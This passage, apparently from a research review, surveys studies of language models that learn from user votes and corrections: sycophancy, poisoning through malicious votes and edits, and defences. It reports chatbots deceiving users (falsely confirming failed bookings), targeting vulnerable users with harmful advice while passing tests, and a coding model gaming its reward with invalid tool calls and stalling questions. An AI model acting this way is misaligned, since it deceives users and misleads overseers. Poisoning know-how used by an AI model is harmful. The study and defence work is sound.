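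Lee (2026) found in *Room to Reconsider* that models can fix many of their errors when told only that an answer seems wrong, if they have room to reason. Lee gave four small models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could then write a reply of limited length before giving a final answer. In the table, MMLU covers academic subjects and ARC covers school science.

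| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |

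Longer replies mostly added corrections. Lee also gives a rule for when challenges help overall. If a is the share of challenged answers that are right, k the share of those that the model abandons, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

This is positive when a is below c/(c + k), which is 76% for Qwen3-4B on MMLU with long replies. Lee challenged every answer, so a was the model's accuracy, 66%, but real users choose which answers to challenge. With the careful users from the opening example, a would be 40%, and a model with these rates would gain about 20 points on the challenged answers. With the less careful users, a would be 77%, and the model would lose about half a point.

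The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lee's models also corrected few errors when their replies were short, and Tran's questions called for short answers with no prompt to reason. Tran explicitly doesn't claim that step-by-step reconsideration would fail. Multiple-choice questions also make errors easier to correct because the right answer is among the options. A model that drops a wrong option and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time, whereas Tran's model had to recall the answer.

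Reply length can't explain everything, though. Tran's model abandoned 60% of its right answers after an empty challenge, while Lee's models abandoned only 4% to 13% with the shortest replies. The studies used different models and questions, and neither tested the other's format. Longer reasoning might help less with trivia, since it can fix a calculation more easily than it can supply a missing name.

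### What it costs to train a model to resist

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguish unsupported yielding, in which a model drops a right answer because the user objects without giving evidence, from rational updating, in which it corrects a wrong answer after seeing evidence. To test yielding, they had a simulated user suggest a wrong answer and ask, "Are you sure?" To test updating, they gave the model a reference note that supported the right answer.

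Before training, four small open models yielded on 17% to 74% of their right answers, averaged over four datasets, and updated on 54% to 64% of their wrong ones. When the same note was phrased as the user's opinion, starting with "I think", they updated 7 to 15 percentage points less often. These models therefore gave too much weight to users' unsupported assertions and discounted evidence when a user presented it.

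The researchers then used DPO to train the models to keep right answers under pressure. Three of the four models yielded less on every dataset, but in nine of those 12 model-dataset pairs they also got worse at updating with at least one of the two ways of presenting the note. In the most extreme case, on a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B's yielding fell by 33 points and its updating from reference notes fell by 54. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, had seldom yielded before the training, which made it yield more.

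Training on both goals together worked better, but it still failed to improve both in seven of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Improving one doesn't have to worsen the other, though. On questions about obscure people and works, joint training cut Llama-3.1-8B's yielding by 47 points and raised its updating by 14 to 20 points.

The tradeoff may exist partly because sycophancy and accepting corrections depend on some of the same parts of the network. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad zeroed 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy in each of two small models. The models deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer corrections, including true ones, from credible sources.

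A similar pattern appeared across larger models when half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% of those from sources described as trustworthy, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98% respectively. Opus 5 would score better on a test that measured only deference to users, but that score would not reflect how rarely it accepted good corrections.

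Teaching models to change their answers only when given reasons would not be enough either, because the reasons can be wrong. Ma and colleagues used only notes that supported the right answer. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), a wrong suggestion with a plausible justification written by another model cut performance by 34% on average. Two other ways of presenting a wrong suggestion cut it by 11% and 7%.

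### When deference becomes a habit

Training on a false correction can do more harm than yielding to it in a chat, because it can spoil many answers instead of one. Suppose an assistant says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and the user replies, "No, it's Sydney." The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues would rescore the original answer with that reply in the context. If "Canberra" becomes less likely, training pushes the model away from the right answer for everyone who asks.

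The model can also learn to give in more generally. If it apologises and changes its answer to "Sydney", the user may thank it. A system that scores answers by how satisfied the user's next message sounds, as *OpenClaw-RL* does, would then probably reward the concession. Even with the careful users from the opening example, 40% of the challenges the model could learn from would be challenges to correct answers. Misconceptions that many users share are especially harmful because they violate HELiX's assumption that feedback is unbiased, and more data doesn't cancel them out.

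A system can try to filter out false corrections before training. SLIFT changes a model's default behaviour only to add what every valid answer must contain, which by definition excludes false claims. But a language model assigns the labels, and it can exclude only the errors it recognises.

Discarding every factual correction would be wasteful. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in strong answers to difficult questions and asked Qwen3-8B to improve the answers. The model fixed 43% of the errors without feedback and 78% with simulated user feedback about them.

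### Choices reward agreement too

Pairwise choices can also teach a model to agree with false claims. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse a model trained on a reward function learned from people's choices. If training runs to its optimum, the new policy is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

where r is the learned reward for answer y to prompt x, and β is how hard training pushes for reward. Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and people's choices have given agreeing answers a reward one point higher than answers that correct her. With β equal to 1, agreement rises to 40%. With β equal to 3, it rises to 83%.

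To see how often this happens, the researchers took prompts that contained a user's error and used public reward models to score answers that agreed with the error and answers that corrected it. The answers that agreed had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

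However, choices don't seem to be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

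Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found the same for bare objections in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Models trained only to predict general text, the first stage, mostly kept their right answers when a user objected. Every later version gave them up more often. The change was already visible after supervised fine-tuning, and training on choices then reduced it in the Tülu-3 family of models and increased it in the OLMo-2 family.

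Replacing choices with corrections therefore wouldn't remove the problem. ILF and similar methods also train by imitation, and a revision that accepts a user's mistake teaches the model that mistake.

Corrections may be more exposed than choices to the bias towards agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture, but haven't tested, that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since people favour answers that match their own beliefs. Developers who collect choices can hire independent judges, but a correction in a chat comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

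A correction in words, such as "No, it's Sydney", states the disputed claim, so a system can check it before training, while a click on the more agreeable answer doesn't reveal the belief behind it. Judging pairs of answers can also miss factual corrections. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at 205 planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed only with feedback. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, compared the answers written with and without the feedback, it preferred the corrected one only 54.6% of the time.

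## When users or models manipulate the feedback

A user who insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney is probably mistaken, but another user might deliberately try, through false corrections, to make a system that learns from its users repeat a falsehood to everyone. A system that is rewarded for pleasing its users may also learn to do so by deceiving them.

### What one user's votes can do

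Planting bad examples in a system's training data is called poisoning. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user could poison a chatbot with only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. The simulated attacker could not write the chatbot's answers. She supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples, and the rest were ordinary feedback.

In one test, the attacker tried to make the model accept claims about an invented animal. Before the attack, Zephyr-7B, a small open model, chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it chose the claim in 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only such scores would have missed the problem. The attack changed the model's weights, so it would have affected every user.

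The number of malicious votes mattered more than their share of the data. In a test with false financial news, 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false story 73% of the time, compared with 34% with none. Hillel and colleagues suggest that malicious votes all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary votes are mostly about other things and don't cancel them out. A large user base therefore doesn't necessarily prevent one determined user from influencing the model.

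The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. The false claims about the animal and the news had no clear effect at first. Even when half of 10,000 examples were malicious, the model gave false answers only 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception and appeared in 60% of the model's solutions. This is probably because it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to change what it has learned. The effect was also much smaller with DPO than with the main training method, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. One-bit feedback is clearly not safe, but these results don't show that one user's votes could easily change a chatbot's knowledge.

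### Do words give an attacker more control?

A correction in words can give a system more information than a vote can, which also helps dishonest users. Someone who writes a correction can spell out what she wants the model to learn, without having to wait, as a voter does, for the model to produce something worth reinforcing. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method of training on follow-up messages can't distinguish well-meaning users from hostile ones.

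The best evidence for this argument comes from another test in *LLM Hypnosis*, in which the attacker supplied the answers as well as the votes. This is similar to letting a user edit a draft and then training on her version. With the same number of malicious examples, the model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of its open-ended answers. With votes alone, it had chosen the false claim in at most 65% of multiple-choice questions, and its open-ended answers had shown no clear effect. However, the test assumed that the system would accept everything the attacker wrote.

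Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *FDI*, studied malicious corrections to programming assistants, which can learn from users' edits to the code they suggest. In one experiment, nine malicious corrections among about 85,000 examples were enough to plant a hidden behaviour, such as suggesting an outdated security protocol. Depending on the behaviour, it appeared in 21% to 69% of the situations meant to trigger it. The model was small and already old at the time, and the aim was different from planting a false fact, so the result doesn't show that nine corrections have the same effect as a hundred votes.

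Another assistant in the study used corrections without being retrained, by looking up earlier ones and giving them to a language model as examples. It accepted 88 of 94 malicious corrections, even though it already rejected large changes to its code. Between 0.6% and 8.8% of other people's test requests then produced what the attacker wanted.

A written correction is somewhat easier to inspect than a vote because it states the disputed claim, but a developer can also read the answer that received the vote. An upvoted answer about an invented animal is no harder to spot than a typed claim about it, and in both cases the reviewer has to recognise that something is wrong.

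Sun and colleagues found that three existing detectors did poorly at spotting malicious code corrections. The most sensitive caught at most 55% of the inserted text while wrongly flagging about 46% of the clean data. These detectors look for statistically unusual examples, and the planted code looked ordinary. A tool that checks code for known security flaws might have done better.

Inspecting words worked much better in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that keep learning during a conversation. These models learn from users' queries rather than from corrections as such. After each query, the system adjusts a small add-on to the model, called an adapter, so that the model predicts that text better. The system discards the adapter when the session ends.

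The researchers ran 100 series of queries, each leading gradually to a harmful request, with and without the updates. Four open models fulfilled more of the harmful requests with the updates, by an average of 13 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share fulfilled rose from 15% to 31%. Most of the increase disappeared when the system learned from harmless or unrelated text instead, so the increase came mainly from the content of the attacker's queries.

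A safety model that read each query flagged all 100 series of queries before the final request. But a detector that looked for suspicious changes in the model's weights flagged none of the 73 successful attacks on Qwen3-8B.

However, the queries became openly harmful, which is what such a safety model is built to detect. Feng and colleagues also tried two kinds of conversation that mostly avoided harmful wording, and the updates gave no consistent advantage there. This is encouraging because it suggests that a screen can often catch the damaging text. A false claim about the stock market would be harder to catch, since nothing in its wording is dangerous.

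### Models that learn to win approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. In conversations modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when users rewarded it for that.

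The researchers then ran the simulation with only 2% of therapy users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from what it knew about them and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training. A developer who checked only average behaviour could easily miss the problem.

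The users were language models, and the researchers decided how they would vote. The study therefore shows what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users would do so. This limitation matters less to the argument because the 2% result shows that a few such users are enough to produce the effect.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

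The feedback was again thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, this time from real users. OpenAI had added them as an extra reward signal in training. It initially thought that this and other changes, including some to the model's memory of users, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't report the effect of the votes alone, so they may not have been the only cause.

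User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small live test seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. If a model has learned to win people's approval, their approval is poor evidence that it is behaving well. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process at the time, but it has since promised to add one and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before these promises, had also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

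### Later evidence from real users

Meta ran a more controlled test with heart reactions, which users of its chatbot leave on about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict these reactions and used its predictions as part of the chatbot's reward. They tested two weights for the predictions in live use.

| Weight on heart reactions | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
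|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. With a higher weight on hearts, it sometimes said goodbye in every message. This shows that training can increase a sign of satisfaction while making the chatbot less helpful, even when the chatbot isn't manipulating anyone through deception.

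*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot. A reward model trained on user data scored the twelfth version higher in more than 70% of comparisons, but people engaged with it less in live use. That version also used far more emojis. The developers corrected both problems in later versions.

The coding tool Cursor uses feedback that is closer to corrections. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company trains its coding model on signs such as whether users keep its edits and whether they send a dissatisfied follow-up. The words in a follow-up count only towards a score. At first, the company discarded examples in which the model had made an invalid call to a tool, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, the model put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions, because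 it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The company fixed both problems by changing the reward.

In a live test, users kept slightly more of the newer model's edits, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by about 3%. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than simulated tests, so each attempt to exploit the reward works like a bug report. That is plausible for code that visibly fails, but less so for a false booking confirmation, which the user may believe until she reaches the airport.

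### Do written reasons reduce manipulation?

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, compared training on choices alone with training on choices and written reasons. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Simulated audiences of 20 people read two versions, wrote down their thoughts and chose a version. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning version, and the other also taught it to predict the audience's thoughts.

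Both methods usually increased harmful behaviour, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. The share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.0% with choices alone and to 4.8% with reasons added. Llama's share fell from 7.8% to 6.6% and 5.5% respectively. El and Zou measured five kinds of harm in each model. In these ten comparisons, adding reasons led to more harm than choices alone in six, less in three and the same amount in one. Most of the differences were smaller than one percentage point, so this is at best weak evidence that reasons make the problem worse.

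The reasons were unlikely to help because the audience saw only the messages. A reader who doesn't know how many people died in an accident can't object that a post inflates the number. Corrections from users who can check the facts might work better.

### Limiting each user's influence

If an attack depends on the number of malicious examples, a developer can limit how many each user contributes. With a limit of five votes each, an attack that needs 100 votes would require 20 accounts. Sun and colleagues estimate that about ten accounts giving ordinary amounts of feedback could poison a programming assistant with 100,000 contributing users. A limit would make attacks harder, but it wouldn't stop someone who can open many accounts.

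Later training on clean data can also remove hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted. When only 0.01% of the examples were malicious, the behaviours disappeared after at most two rounds of this training. When 1% were malicious, they still appeared in 31% to 96% of the intended situations after four rounds.

Another option is to judge each user by her whole record. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this on a program that learns from users' labels whether messages are safe or offensive. Half the simulated users were trolls. The table shows the program's error rate for two kinds of troll, one who mislabels most messages and one who submits only subtly offensive messages and labels them safe.

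| What the system removes before training | Mostly wrong labels | Only offensive messages, labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious messages | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Suspicious users, then suspicious messages | 12% | 28% |
| All the wrong labels, if it knew them | 8% | 5% |

Combining the two checks worked well against the first kind of troll, and when there were no trolls it raised the error only from 4% to 5%. Against the second kind, every one of these checks gave worse results than using no check. The program used its own predictions to decide which labels were suspicious, and those predictions came from data that the trolls had already distorted.

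### Agreement between users

*Learning to love diligent trolls* (2023) has several users label the same message and fits a statistical model of how each one behaves. The inferred labels were accurate even when most users were trolls, as long as the trolls were consistent. Trolls who answered at random did more damage, whereas a user who always gives the wrong answer is informative once the model has identified that pattern.

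But requiring agreement doesn't always improve training. In *CharacterFlywheel*, three people judged each pair of replies. A reward model trained only on unanimous judgements was right about 70.9% of the time, and one trained on a single randomly chosen judgement per pair did just as well. The judges disagreed honestly about which reply was more engaging, so this is weak evidence about whether requiring agreement protects against attacks.

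Trolls are harder to detect by checking whether users agree when the feedback is corrections rather than choices between two options, because even sincere users rarely correct the same answer in the same way. For example, one may want a shorter email and another a longer one.

### Separate copies and written principles

A system can keep what it learns from each user in a separate copy or adapter. In the setup that Feng and colleagues studied, a poisoned adapter affected only the attacker's own session. This protects other users, but it doesn't protect a user from a system that learns to manipulate her. Williams and colleagues expect, though they didn't test it, that separate copies would make such manipulation worse, because training could fit the model more closely to one person's weaknesses.

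The researchers tested several ways of using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. In one version, GPT-4o-mini applied a set of written principles. Screening often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, so the results don't show that the principles gave a reliable advantage. Adding general safety examples to the training data improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests but did little to fix its underlying behaviour, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

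The screen failed for different reasons in different settings. In the therapy conversations, it removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking task, the screen stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about failed bookings. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, and the screen often failed to remove these examples.
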